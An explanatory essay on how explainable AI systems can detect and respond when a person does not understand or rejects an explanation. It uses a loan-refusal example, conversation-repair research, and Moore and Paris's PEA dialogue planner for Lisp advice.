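# What an AI system should do when its explanation is not accepted

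## What did Miller ask, and what can "not accepted" mean?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research on systems that can give people reasons for their outputs, such as why a program turned down a loan application or read a scan as a sign of glaucoma. Researchers first worked on the problem for expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. They returned to it in the 2010s, as machine learning models whose workings were much harder to understand came into use. Most of this research is about how to produce an explanation, and much less is about what happens after it reaches a person, who may not accept it.

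Miller (2018) took up that later stage in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. The survey, which first circulated in 2017, draws on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other and considers what AI builders could learn from them. In its terms, the explainer gives an explanation and the explainee receives it. The thing explained is a particular fact, such as an event or a decision, rather than a general scientific law. When a lender's software tells an applicant why it refused her a loan, the software is the explainer, the applicant is the explainee, and the refusal is the thing explained.

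Miller raises the question late in the survey, in the part on explanation as conversation. He argues that agents that truly explain themselves will, in many settings, have to do so interactively. As an example of why, he ends the subsection by asking what such an agent should do "if the explainee does not accept a selected explanation". The survey then describes related work, including Douglas Walton's rules for explanatory dialogue and a text planner by Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris that could recover from misunderstandings, but it offers no general answer.

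In Miller's question, an explanation is "selected" because people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, which could be an endless list, so explainers pick one or two causes. If that choice fails, the explainer often has other true things to say and must decide which to try. Miller does not define "accept". Elsewhere, in a remark on whether simpler explanations might build more trust than likelier ones, he lists understanding an explanation and accepting it as separate effects, so an explainee could fully understand an explanation and still not accept it.

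### Explanation as conversation

Miller takes much of his account of explanation from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who divided explaining into two stages. The explainer first finds out why something happened, then conveys the cause to someone else. Hilton treats the second stage as a conversation, which succeeds when it resolves a puzzle for the other person by closing a gap in what they know.

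*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) applies the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation to explanations, which should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. An explainer can get the cause right and still break one of these rules. Miller recounts an example from Hilton's work: the space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere. Oxygen was a known cause of the explosion, while the faulty seal was only a likely one, but the seal is the better explanation because the explainer can assume that everyone already knows about the oxygen.

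People seem to adjust to their listeners in this way. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a partner, who was actually one of the researchers. Some participants believed the partner already knew about George's character, some believed the partner knew the circumstances of the fight, and some believed the partner knew neither. In their explanations, participants chose causes they thought would be new to the partner.

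Some philosophers give conversation less weight. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that psychologists have drawn heavily on the philosophy of explanation, while philosophers have been slower to draw on psychology. *Resisting Explanation* treats communication as secondary because people also explain things to themselves, and an account of how one person passes understanding to another does not cover how anyone first comes to understand something. This is a fair objection to Hilton's model as a theory of all explanation, but it does not weaken the model much for Miller's question, which arises only when one party explains something to another.

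The conversational view still needed to distinguish explanations that report causes from those that back up claims. In *Explaining in conversation*, Antaki and Leudar (1992) analysed the explanations in one ordinary conversation and found that most of what looked like reports of causes in fact backed up claims. One conversation is weak evidence of how common this is in general, but the distinction holds however common it is.

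Their example is the sentence "The water is hot because the central heating is on". This explains why the water is hot if the hearer already believes that it is, but if the hearer doubts it, the same sentence is an argument that the water should be hot because the heating is on. *Resisting Explanation* makes the same distinction. An explanation helps someone understand why a settled conclusion holds, whereas an argument gives reasons to believe the conclusion.

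Miller concludes that an explainer must be ready to defend the claims in its explanation. This may matter more for automated decisions than for everyday talk. *Resisting Explanation* reports that people may dismiss an explanation as irrelevant to what they wanted to know, but typically do not question the information in it, because they assume that the explainer has access to the facts. A loan applicant has no reason to assume this, since she probably knows her own debts better than the lender does.

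### Five replies to one refusal

Suppose a lender's software refuses an applicant a loan and explains that her debts are 45% of her income. She might reply in any of these ways.

| The applicant's reply | Why she does not accept the explanation |
|---|---|
| "What counts as debt?" | She does not understand part of it |
| "I asked why my sister got one and I didn't" | It answers a different question from hers |
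| "My debts are 20%" | She does not believe the claim |
| "That is no reason to refuse me" | She believes the reason but does not accept the decision |
| "Why assume that student debt makes me unreliable?" | She refuses an assumption behind it |

All five replies are cases of non-acceptance, meaning any reaction that shows the explanation has not worked. "What counts as debt?" shows that the applicant has not understood the explanation. The other replies are rejections, because she understands what the lender told her but turns it down. The lender owes her some response in every case, at least if *Explanatory Obligations* (Khalifa and Millson, 2020) is right that people must explain something exactly when their role makes them responsible for answering that question.

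"What counts as debt?" is the easiest reply to deal with. The right response is to explain again in plainer words. The lender says which items it added up, for example credit cards, the car loan and the student loan, but not the rent.

It would do nothing for the applicant who asked about her sister. According to Hilton, every why-question has an implicit "rather than" in it, and a different contrast calls for a different answer. He illustrates this with the question of why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the contrast is with defeating Japan by conventional means, his answer is that an island-by-island campaign would have taken many lives. If the contrast is with North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 the United States didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies.

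The applicant compared herself with her sister, but the lender evidently took her to be asking why she got a refusal rather than the usual approval. Miller suggests comparison with typical cases as a default, which is sensible when someone names no contrast. If the sister's debts also come to 45% of income, the lender's reason is true but doesn't explain the difference between them. The lender has to find something that does differ, perhaps a longer record of repayment, and may then also have to decide whether it can disclose the sister's affairs.

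*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a system that handles a related mismatch, between the conclusion a user wants to draw and the explanation on the screen. The system checks whether the explanation can support that conclusion. If it can't, the system tells the user which property of the explanation prevents it and offers a different kind of explanation that can. For example, a borrower who reads that she would have got the loan with lower debts may conclude that debt was the most important factor in the decision. The explanation she read cannot establish that, so the system would tell her why and then show her how much each factor counted.

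### Disputing the decision

The three remaining replies dispute something in the decision itself, and a little notation helps to show what. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe automated lending roughly as follows. The lender holds recorded data about the applicant, $\tilde{x}$. A model turns the data into an estimated probability that she will repay, $\hat{p}(\tilde{x})$. The lender approves the loan if

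$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ expresses how much risk of default the lender is willing to take.

An applicant who says "My debts are 20%" is disputing the data, $\tilde{x}$. The exchange is now an argument rather than an explanation, as in the hot-water example, and the lender needs evidence for its figure, including which accounts and balances it used and on what date. The lender also needs to check the figure, which may be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues count incorrect data as grounds for reversal by the lender's own standards if the correct data would have led to a different decision. If the corrected figure lifts the estimate above the threshold, the lender should approve the loan. If the corrected figure does not, the refusal stands, but the applicant is due another explanation because the first was false.

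An applicant who asks "Why assume that student debt makes me unreliable?" accepts the debt figure but disputes the estimate the model derives from it, $\hat{p}$. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of arguments, which *Record Sufficiency* (2026) uses in discussing what records of decisions should preserve, distinguishes disputes about the figure from disputes about the inference. In this layout, an argument has a claim, the data offered for it, a warrant that justifies the step from data to claim, and backing for the warrant. Here the data are the applicant's debts, and the warrant is something like "people with debts this high often fail to repay". Bank statements don't answer an objection to the warrant, so the lender needs backing, such as the repayment history of borrowers whose debts are mostly student loans.

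The backing may be weak. Freiesleben and colleagues describe cases of predictive multiplicity, in which several models have equal empirical and theoretical support but disagree about the same person. If an equally good model would have approved the applicant, she has a serious case, and her question has revealed a problem that rewording the original explanation would not have.

"That is no reason to refuse me" is harder to classify because the applicant could mean at least two things. She may have other facts in mind that outweigh her debts, such as a signed contract for a much better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call this neglected overruling evidence, and the lender should look at it. Or she may accept the lender's calculation but think the lender too cautious, in which case she disputes the threshold, $\tau$, or even the practice of lending by predicted repayment. Freiesleben and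 colleagues leave such disputes aside because the disputes concern the lender's norms and not its beliefs about her.

More detail about how the software reached its result will not settle a dispute over norms. *Record Sufficiency* adopts a distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. The applicant has received an explanation but wants a justification. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that the two sides may not agree on what would count as a justification.

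Telling her that she could have the loan if she brought her debts down to 35% is what researchers call recourse. It suits an applicant who accepts the refusal as correct and wants a different result next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, contrast it with contesting, which aims to change the decision already made. They quote the European Union's data protection regulation, which provides for human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a right "to contest the decision". Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, draw a similar aim from Miller's survey. They want interactive methods that let affected people discuss and challenge decisions as well as understand them.

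Explaining again therefore cannot be the general answer to Miller's question. A lender's system that answered every objection by explaining the 45% more clearly would satisfy only the applicant who did not know what counted as debt. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, reach a similar conclusion about disagreement between people and AI agents in general. In their view, uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may require negotiation. They add that a disagreement need not mean anyone has made a mistake, because people can legitimately rank values differently.

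### The police officer and the speeding driver

A formal model of explanation can easily fail to distinguish not understanding an explanation from not accepting it. Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, built a logic in which an explainer and an explainee converse until the explainee is satisfied. The explainee understands an explanation if she can justify every premise and every step in it, and she marks each statement 1 or 0 accordingly. In their example, a chatbot tells a user to drink more water because he is sick and sickness leads to fluid loss. The user marks "sick" with 1 and "fluid loss" with 0. The chatbot infers that the problem is the step between them, and gives the simpler explanation that sickness makes him thirsty, so he should drink. Luo and colleagues prove that such a conversation can succeed if the explainer knows an explanation that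 the explainee can understand.

In this scheme, the loan applicant would mark "debts are 45% of income" with 0 if she did not know what counted as debt, and also if she knew the figure was wrong. The explainer could not tell which was the case. The model also cannot represent an explainer that is wrong, such as a lender with a false figure on file, because its logic allows agents to justify only what is true and lets an explainer offer only what it can justify.

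Luo and colleagues recognise that understanding an explanation is not enough to make someone accept it. In their conclusion, they give the example of a police officer who does not accept a driver's explanation that he was speeding because he was heading for a party. The officer can understand and believe this and still write the ticket. To handle such cases, they say, their framework would need standards of evaluation such as values and personal norms. Describing the party in more detail will not help the driver. The officer might have accepted a hospital emergency as a reason, but that was not why the driver was speeding.

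## How can an explainer tell that its explanation has failed?

If a loan applicant asks "What counts as debt?", her question shows the lender's software both that the explanation failed and where. Other reactions are much less informative. She might type "Huh?", repeat her question, mention a fact that doesn't fit the explanation, close the window and never return, or even say "I see" when she doesn't understand. The software has to recognise that the explanation failed before it can work out what went wrong.

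### Requests and corrections

People face the same problem whenever they talk. Researchers who study recorded conversations use the word "repair" for how people notice and fix problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. In 1977, Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks set out the basic scheme, which sorts repairs by who starts them and who carries them out, as *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) recounts. Suppose a man says he loved Paris when he means London. He may correct himself at once, his listener may correct him, or the listener may ask "I thought you went to London?" and leave the correction to him.

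Listeners seldom correct a speaker directly. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (Goddard and Gillespie, 2025) summarises studies in which speakers repaired their own words in 16–24% of utterances, while listeners repaired the speaker's words in only 3–6%. An explainee who thinks an explanation is wrong may therefore phrase her objection as a question.

Such questions vary in how much they reveal. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, a study of repair in Vietnamese, lists five forms that the 1977 paper found in English. If the lender says "Your debts are 45% of your income", the applicant could reply with "Huh?", a question word ("Whose?"), a repeated phrase with a question word ("45% of what?"), a repeated phrase alone ("45%?"), or her guess at the meaning ("You mean before tax?").

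*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) measured how often people ask for repair in informal conversation with family and friends. In 48.5 hours of video, covering 12 languages that included English, Mandarin, Lao and Argentine Sign Language, there were 2,053 requests, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Most were of three types. An open request, such as "Huh?", doesn't specify the problem. A restricted request, such as "Who?", asks about one part of what the speaker said. An offer, such as "She had a boy?", proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

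People in all 12 languages tended to choose the most specific type they could. This is more work for the listener, since offers averaged 13 characters and open requests fewer than 4, but it saves work for the speaker, who may only have to say "yes".

Open requests, such as "Huh?", were more common when something had interfered with hearing. In the researchers' statistical model, a request had a 39% chance of being open under normal conditions and a 78% chance when there was noise. The chance fell to 9% when the problem lay in an answer rather than a question. An explanation is usually an answer, so in ordinary conversation a "Huh?" after one would be unusual if the listener had heard it properly. Noise doesn't affect a person reading an explanation on a screen, so her "Huh?" may well mean that she is too lost to say what she doesn't follow, but this is a guess because Dingemanse and colleagues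 did not study writing.

A listener's "Huh?" is an easily recognised sign that an explanation may have failed. *Is "Huh?" a Universal Word?* found a word of roughly the same form in 31 languages. Finding the cause is harder, though Moore and Paris's planner could try to trace a "Huh?" to a faulty assumption it had made about the listener.

Even a precise request can be ambiguous about how the explanation failed. "45%?" could mean that the applicant isn't sure she read the figure correctly, or that she doesn't believe it. Her tone might make this clear in speech, but in text the lender has to guess or ask.

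A repeated question is even more ambiguous. An applicant who asks a second time why the lender refused her may not have understood the explanation, may have meant a different question, or may be rejecting the reason she got. She may also be checking whether the software gives the same answer twice. One student did something like this with ChatGPT and complained, "Your answers are different even though the question didn't change."

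"No, I meant" is a much clearer sign that an explanation has failed. Goddard and Gillespie describe this as a repair in the third turn, where one person speaks, the other's reply reveals a misreading, and the first person corrects it. When an explainee does this, the explainer has misunderstood her question. The applicant who asked about her sister, for example, could say "No, I meant compared with my sister."

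### What students type to ChatGPT

*Learning to Live with AI* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how often people send such signals to an AI system. The researchers collected the full ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university, a total of 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. They read 1,882 of these to draw up categories, then had the language model GPT-4o label the whole set.

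In their first paper on these histories, *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), Ammari, Chen and colleagues put 1,057 messages, a little under 10% of everything they labelled, in a category for remarks about the exchange itself or the student's own progress. Four of its subcategories can signal that an answer has failed.

| What the student does | Example | Share of the 1,057 messages |
|---|---|---|
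| Expresses uncertainty or confusion | "i dont get how to do that" | 22% |
| Asks for clarification or more detail | "write that in simpler words" | 16% |
| Expresses frustration | "thats still wrong" | 10% |
| Corrects or rephrases an earlier request | "no i mean without using boolean" | 6% |

The four add up to about 5% of all labelled messages, and many of these concern code or essays rather than explanations. The shares are also rough. The researchers found good agreement between GPT-4o's labels and human judgments, but only for the five broadest categories, so nobody knows how accurately it told a repair from a request for clarification. GPT-4o also had to give each message a single label, so a student who corrected ChatGPT and complained in the same message would have been counted under only one of the two.

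The histories also contain signals that would be hard to catch by reading one message at a time. One student was preparing for an exam in the programming language R, and in 141 turns ChatGPT apologised more than 20 times without getting the code right. The student then began entering slightly different versions of the same command. Ammari and colleagues interpret these as tests of whether ChatGPT could be relied on at all. If they are right, messages that looked like new questions were a sign that the student had stopped believing the answers.

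### Refusals without a "no"

A reply such as "That's still wrong" rejects an explanation openly. But a reply can also reject a statement without contradicting it, as the computational linguist Marilyn Walker showed in the 1990s. Suppose one person says "There's a man in the garage" and another answers "There's something in the garage." The answer follows from the first statement but still rejects it, because someone who agreed that it was a man would have had no reason to say less.

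An applicant could do the same to a lender. If the lender's explanation is that she paid late on three accounts, she might answer, "I was late on one of them." Her answer would be literally true even if she had paid late on all three, but she evidently means that the lender is wrong about the other two. A program that checked only for contradictions would count her answer as agreement.

Looking for the word "no" doesn't work either. If the lender says "You can't afford this loan", then "Yes, I can" rejects the claim and "No, I can't" accepts it. The explainer has to consider whether the reply is positive or negative relative to the statement it answers. Schlöder and Fernandez, in *The Role of Polarity in Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue*, built a model that makes this comparison and tested it on a collection of recorded telephone calls and another of recorded meetings. They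 found that the comparison greatly helped to tell rejections from acceptances in both.

It would not help with the man in the garage, where both sentences are positive, or with the applicant who says "My debts are 20%." Her reply rejects the explanation only because her debts can't be both 20% and 45% of her income, and a program has to compare the two claims to detect the conflict. Current language models can probably make most inferences of this kind. They have more difficulty detecting a rejection when the explainee writes nothing about the explanation.

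### Silence

In conversation, silence can be a form of acceptance. Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer argued in 1989 that people don't simply assume that others have understood them. They look for evidence, and carry on once they have enough for the purpose at hand. Clark and Schaefer listed five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- The listener keeps paying attention.
- The listener moves on to a relevant next remark.
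- The listener nods or says something like "uh-huh".
- The listener shows what she has understood, for example by paraphrasing it.
- The listener repeats the speaker's words exactly.

This evidence supports a claim about understanding, which is all Clark and Schaefer mean by "acceptance". The police officer who tells the speeding driver "So you were late for a party" has accepted the driver's explanation in this sense, even while writing the ticket.

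A listener who quietly watches the speaker gives the weakest evidence on the list, and a chatbot doesn't get even that, because it can't detect whether anyone is still reading. One student in the ChatGPT histories was looking for a novel. ChatGPT offered a title with a detailed synopsis and a publication date after its stated knowledge cutoff. When the student asked where to find the book, it could only suggest bookstores and libraries. The student didn't object, asked one unrelated question and let the session lapse. Ammari and colleagues interpret this as a loss of trust, which is plausible, but a satisfied student could have left the same record.

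Asking "Did that answer your question?" may not reveal whether an explanation has failed, since people often leave written questions unanswered. In the 3,750 Reddit discussions that Goddard and Gillespie analysed, 58% contained at least one request for repair, but 45% of the requests got no reply. Users have even less obligation to reply to a chatbot than strangers on a public forum have to reply to each other.

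A system that keeps records could also check whether a user goes silent over a longer period. In the student histories, frustration, requests for clarification and repairs in one week were associated with less use of ChatGPT the next week, according to Ammari and colleagues' 2025 paper. But the paper's two statistical analyses gave conflicting results for inconsistent answers, which were associated with less use the following week in one and a longer time before students gave up on ChatGPT in the other. The second result is weak because the analysis fitted 23 variables to data from only 34 students. Students also stop using a chatbot because the semester ends, so silence doesn't always mean that an explanation failed.

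### When the explainee says "I see"

The opposite mistake is to believe an explainee who says she has understood. "I see" ranks in the middle of Clark and Schaefer's list. People say it for many reasons, including politeness and a wish to end the conversation, and they can also sincerely think they have understood when they haven't.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this kind of error in 2002 and named it the illusion of explanatory depth. In their first experiment, graduate students rated how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell because the students discovered how much they didn't know when they tried to explain the devices. In later experiments, people overestimated their knowledge much less when it concerned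 facts, such as the capitals of countries, or the plots of films.

These students rated knowledge they already had, while an explainee judges something she has just heard, so the result applies only by analogy. It does suggest that asking "Do you understand?" is a poor check. The students answered a very similar question in good faith, and they rated their understanding too highly until they had to produce an explanation themselves.

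In Douglas Walton's model of explanatory dialogue, the two parties can switch to what he calls an examination, in which the explainer asks questions to test whether the explainee has understood. Walton took the idea of the test from the philosopher Michael Scriven, who held that it must use new questions. Someone who can repeat "My debts are 45% of my income" may remember the sentence without understanding it.

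The lender could ask the applicant whether the 45% figure would change if her rent went up by $200 a month. It wouldn't, because the lender doesn't count rent as debt. If she thinks the figure covers all her monthly bills, she will say it would. She could also guess correctly, so the lender should ask for her reason too. Even a perfect answer would show only that she understands how the lender reached the figure, not that she accepts 45% as a reason to refuse her.

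Such a test can annoy people, and Moore and Paris thought it out of place when someone only wants advice. A student expects a tutor to ask questions, but a person who has just been refused a loan is unlikely to put up with a quiz about it. Clark and Schaefer's standard of enough evidence for the purpose at hand suggests when the annoyance is worth it. If a patient is about to change the dose of a drug because of an explanation, a question or two is worth asking because a mistake could injure her. If the explanation is only for a film recommendation, "I see" is enough evidence.

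Sometimes the explainee supplies the evidence without being asked. An applicant who says "So if I paid off the car, I'd be under the limit?" has shown how she understood the explanation. Dingemanse and colleagues would call this an offer, which the lender can confirm or correct.

### Watching the explainee

A human explainer also watches the other person's face. Machines have usually had much less evidence. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding* cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who in 1987 identified two situations in which unequal access to information hinders repair. Suchman had filmed people using a photocopier with a built-in help system that could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button. Sometimes people thought that something had gone wrong when it hadn't. At other times they misunderstood an instruction, but the machine registered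 their action as correct and went on to the next step.

Cameras and microphones could narrow this gap. *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, 2023) reviews work on how people react when a robot gets something wrong. People may show uncertainty through their gaze, head movements, facial expression or tone of voice without putting it into words. In one example, a woman who can't follow what a robot wants smiles and looks towards it instead of asking for clarification.

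Kontogiorgos gives no figures for how accurately a machine can read such signs. He wrote in 2023 that the field lacked data-driven methods for detecting in real time that someone needs an explanation. The woman's smile shows why this is difficult, since she might equally have smiled because the robot amused her. A robot that detected the smile would have reason to ask whether she was lost, but not to start its explanation again.

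## How does a dialogue planner repair an explanation that was not understood?

When an explainee says only "Huh?", the explainer would do better to find and explain the part that caused the trouble than to put everything in plainer words. It also has to keep track of what it has already tried, or it may repeat the sentence that the explainee didn't understand.

Johanna Moore, William Swartout and Cécile Paris built a text planner that repairs explanations for expert systems, and described it in a series of papers from 1989 onwards. The planner works out what an explanation should achieve, then chooses sentences to achieve it. It keeps the plan and returns to it if the user objects. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) presents this as a remedy for the expert systems of the time, which could not clarify an explanation or answer a follow-up question in context.

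Other researchers had mostly tried to produce the right explanation at the first attempt. Their programs relied on a user model, which is the explainer's representation of the explainee's knowledge, beliefs and goals. Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, argue that nobody can guarantee that such a model is complete or correct, and that human experts manage without one. In a conversation that Moore recorded, a teacher was explaining a programming exercise to a student, who at one point could only say "Oh... uh... uh...". The teacher suggested another way to solve the problem, and the student then raised a specific objection. The conversation worked even though the teacher evidently hadn't known in advance what the student would find hard.

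### A piece of advice about Lisp

The planner's best-documented example comes from the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), an expert system that advises people on code they have written in Lisp. The user gives PEA a program and chooses whether to improve its readability, efficiency or maintainability (how easily programmers can change it later). PEA then recommends changes of style without analyzing what the program is for.

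In the example, the user chooses readability and maintainability, and PEA recommends replacing `(SETQ X 1)` with `(SETF X 1)`. Both instructions store the value 1 in the variable X. SETQ works only on a simple variable, which is a storage location named by a symbol such as X, while SETF works on any generalized variable, a wider class that includes locations a program reaches through an access function.

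For example, Lisp builds lists out of pairs called conses, and the functions CAR and CDR access the first and second halves of a pair. The instruction `(SETF (CAR P) 1)` puts 1 into the first half of the pair P, which SETQ cannot do. PEA counts a change as good for maintainability if it replaces a construct with a more general one, so it chooses SETF over SETQ.

A user could easily write Lisp programs without knowing the term "generalized variable", and the repair has to work for such a user.

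### Why a template cannot recover

A programmer could have PEA produce its advice from a template, a fixed sequence of slots to fill in. Researchers on text generation in the 1980s used a flexible kind of template called a schema. In *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues* (1993), Moore and Paris sketch a schema for PEA that would recommend the replacement, contrast SETQ with SETF, and define "generalized variable". With it, PEA could efficiently produce a coherent paragraph.

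The schema specifies the order of the parts but not the purpose of each one, which becomes a problem when the user doesn't accept the paragraph. A contrast between two things can persuade someone to replace one with the other, help her tell them apart, or define an unfamiliar thing in terms of a familiar one. If PEA offered the contrast to persuade her, it could try citing expert opinion next, but that wouldn't help someone who needed a definition. A program that has stored only the contrast's position in the text has no basis for choosing what to try next, so it can only look for another way to achieve the purpose of the whole text.

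Moore and Paris illustrate this with a program that tells a user how to take a machine apart. It tells her to remove the cover and says she will need the Phillips screwdriver, which is in the top drawer of the toolbox. It then asks whether she has the screwdriver, and she says no because she doesn't know which tool it means. If the program has recorded only that it gave a fact about the screwdriver's circumstances, it will look for similar facts, such as how long the screwdriver has been in the toolbox. If it has recorded that it gave the location to help her identify the screwdriver, it can instead tell her that the tool has a yellow handle and a cone-shaped head.

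Listing each sentence's effects would not be enough either. The planner Mark Maybury described in 1992 stored several effects for most of its operations, but Moore and Paris object that it did not mark which one was the aim. When an explanation fails, such a planner cannot tell whether it failed to achieve its aim or only a side effect that never mattered.

### How the planner builds an explanation

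PEA's planner therefore starts from communicative goals. These are changes that a piece of text should bring about in the user's knowledge, beliefs or aims, for example that she knows what a generalized variable is, or that she wants to replace SETQ with SETF. To achieve them, the planner draws on a library of plan operators, each of which describes one strategy for explaining something. An operator has up to four parts:

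- The effect is the goal that the operator can achieve.
- The constraints are conditions that should hold before the planner uses the operator.
- The nucleus is the main thing to say, or a smaller goal that leads to it.
- The satellites are further goals that support the nucleus, and some of them are optional.

The last two terms come from Rhetorical Structure Theory, William Mann and Sandra Thompson's account of how the parts of a text relate to each other. If someone invites you to a party and adds that the food will be good, the invitation is the nucleus and the remark about the food is a satellite that gives you a reason to accept. The invitation makes sense on its own, but the remark would be puzzling without it.

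PEA's operator for recommending an action has the effect that the user wants to do it. Its nucleus is a plain recommendation, and it has two optional satellites, one to persuade the user and one to make sure she knows how to carry out the action. The planner leaves out optional satellites in terse mode and includes those the user seems to need in verbose mode. In the 1992 example it is in terse mode, so PEA begins by telling the user to make the replacement, without giving a reason.

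The user asks "Why?", and the planner adopts the goal of persuading her. One operator for this purpose motivates an action by a goal, provided that the action is a step towards that goal and the user shares it. The planner finds six goals in the record of PEA's reasoning, ranging from making this particular kind of replacement to improving the program as a whole. The user model contains two of them: improving the program, which she presumably wants because she is using PEA, and making it more maintainable, which she has asked for. The planner picks maintainability because it is the more specific goal.

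The planner treats PEA's knowledge of Lisp as correct, so it rejects an operator at once if that knowledge does not satisfy a constraint. But it treats its user model as incomplete, so if a constraint requires a fact about the user that is missing from the model, the planner may assume that fact and continue.

The planner breaks goals into smaller ones until every branch ends in a simple speech act, such as informing or recommending, which another program turns into English. The result is a text plan, a tree that links each sentence to the goal it serves. The planner also records every assumption it made about the user and every usable operator it passed over in this plan. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, stress that the program can reason about the text plan later, as well as use it to produce sentences.

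### Choosing between strategies

Often several operators could achieve the same goal. The planner scores each candidate on five points:

- how many assumptions about the user it requires
- how many concepts it uses that the user already knows
- how many concepts it uses that have already come up in the conversation
- how specific it is
- how much text it will produce

The planner scales each of these to at most 1, usually by dividing by the highest count among the candidates. It then multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. For an operator $o$, with scores $s_i(o)$ and weights $w_i$, the total is

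$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i \, s_i(o).$$

A weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A weight of −0.9 on assumptions, for instance, tells the planner to avoid them strongly.

The first two points on the list can give different results. One operator might explain a new concept by comparing it with a concept that the user knows. Another might mention one concept the user knows and one that she may not. Each uses one familiar concept, so only the number of assumptions would favour the first operator.

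### Two "Huh?"s

PEA's answer to "Why?" is hard to follow, and the user responds with "Huh?" PEA says that it is trying to improve maintainability, and it defines a change that improves maintainability as one whose right-hand side has a more general use than its left-hand side. It adds that SETF can assign a value to any generalized variable, but SETQ only to a simple variable.

The planner searches the text plan for something that could have gone wrong. When it planned the sentence about SETF, its user model did not show that the user knew the term "generalized variable". In verbose mode, it would have defined the term immediately, and Moore and Paris mention that a system could also ask the user whether she knows it. The planner was in terse mode, so it assumed that she knew the term and recorded the assumption. Because that assumption may be wrong, it now adopts the goal of making sure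 that she knows what a generalized variable is.

The planner can use three of its operators for describing a concept here. It cannot use a fourth, which draws an analogy, because PEA has no suitable concept to compare with a generalized variable. None of the three requires a new assumption about the user, and Moore and Paris suppose that they differ only in the number of familiar concepts they involve.

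| Way to describe a generalized variable | Concepts the user model lists as known | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Name the class it belongs to and say what sets it apart | Storage location, access function | 2/4 |
| Start from a simple variable and generalize | Storage location, access function, simple variable, symbol | 4/4 |
| Give examples | The CAR of a cons, the CDR of a cons | 2/4 |

Some of these concepts were in the user model because PEA assumes that every user knows a few basic terms, including "symbol", "storage location" and "access function". It inferred the others from the user's program, which contained SETQ, CAR and CDR.

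The planner chooses the operator that generalizes from a simple variable because it has the highest score. PEA explains that simple variables are storage locations named by symbols, and that generalized variables extend this idea to storage locations that any access function can name.

This repair is sensible, but it is based on a guess about what confused the user. The problem may have been the definition with the right-hand and left-hand sides, which is the most awkward sentence in the answer. The planner addressed "generalized variable" because the only assumption it had recorded was that the user knew that term. The same method would suit the loan applicant who doesn't know what counts as debt. If the lender's software had recorded its assumption that she knew, it could define the term even if she only said "Huh?"

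PEA's user says "Huh?" again. With no recorded assumption left to question, the planner treats the whole description as having failed and returns to the operators it passed over. Naming the class and giving examples had tied at 2/4, but the planner now follows a separate set of recovery rules. One rule is to give examples after a description of a concept fails, if there are examples the user will recognise. PEA tells her that the CAR of a cons is a generalized variable, which the access function CAR names, and that the same is true of CDR.

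Teachers sometimes follow this order too. In another conversation the researchers collected, a teacher told a student that the programming language C is "call-by-value" and explained the term in general words. When the student then asked what call-by-value was, the teacher recognised that her explanation hadn't worked and described a procedure that copies a variable with the value 3 and adds 1 to the copy, leaving the original at 3.

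Moore and Paris's reason for starting with the general description is that it covers many cases at once, whereas someone who hears only examples has to work out what they have in common. Examples are more useful afterwards, when they can help her understand the description.

PEA's examples might fix a problem that the planner could not have found. The failed description used the term "access function", which PEA presumes all users know. If the user didn't understand that term, no recorded assumption would have led the planner to it. The examples name two access functions from her own program, so they might still help her by luck.

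### When there is no assumption to question

A false entry in the user model does more harm than a missing one. If the model had wrongly listed "generalized variable" as a term the user knew, the planner would have used the term without recording an assumption, and it would have had no specific assumption to check when she first said "Huh?" According to Moore and Paris, the planner would then conclude that the whole explanation had failed and try to plan a new one. If it had no other strategy left, it would show the user a menu of questions it could answer about the explanation, including "What is a generalized variable?"

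Planning the explanation again may not help much in this case. The false entry would still be in the user model, so the new explanation could easily use the same term. The menu is more likely to work because it lets the user identify the problem herself, and she may recognise it when she sees it even if she couldn't have described it. It might be better to offer the menu as soon as the planner has no assumption to question, so she doesn't have to read a second long explanation. Moore and Paris do not compare the two orders.

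The risk of false entries is considerable because PEA infers a lot from little evidence. If a function appears in the user's program, PEA concludes that she knows the function, what it is for and the concepts involved. She may have copied the line from someone else or used the function incorrectly. Moore and Paris accept that the inference is too simple, but argue that such errors are not critical because the user can always ask a follow-up question. That is true if she reaches the menu, but a less patient user might give up after the second unhelpful explanation.

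### "I don't see why I should"

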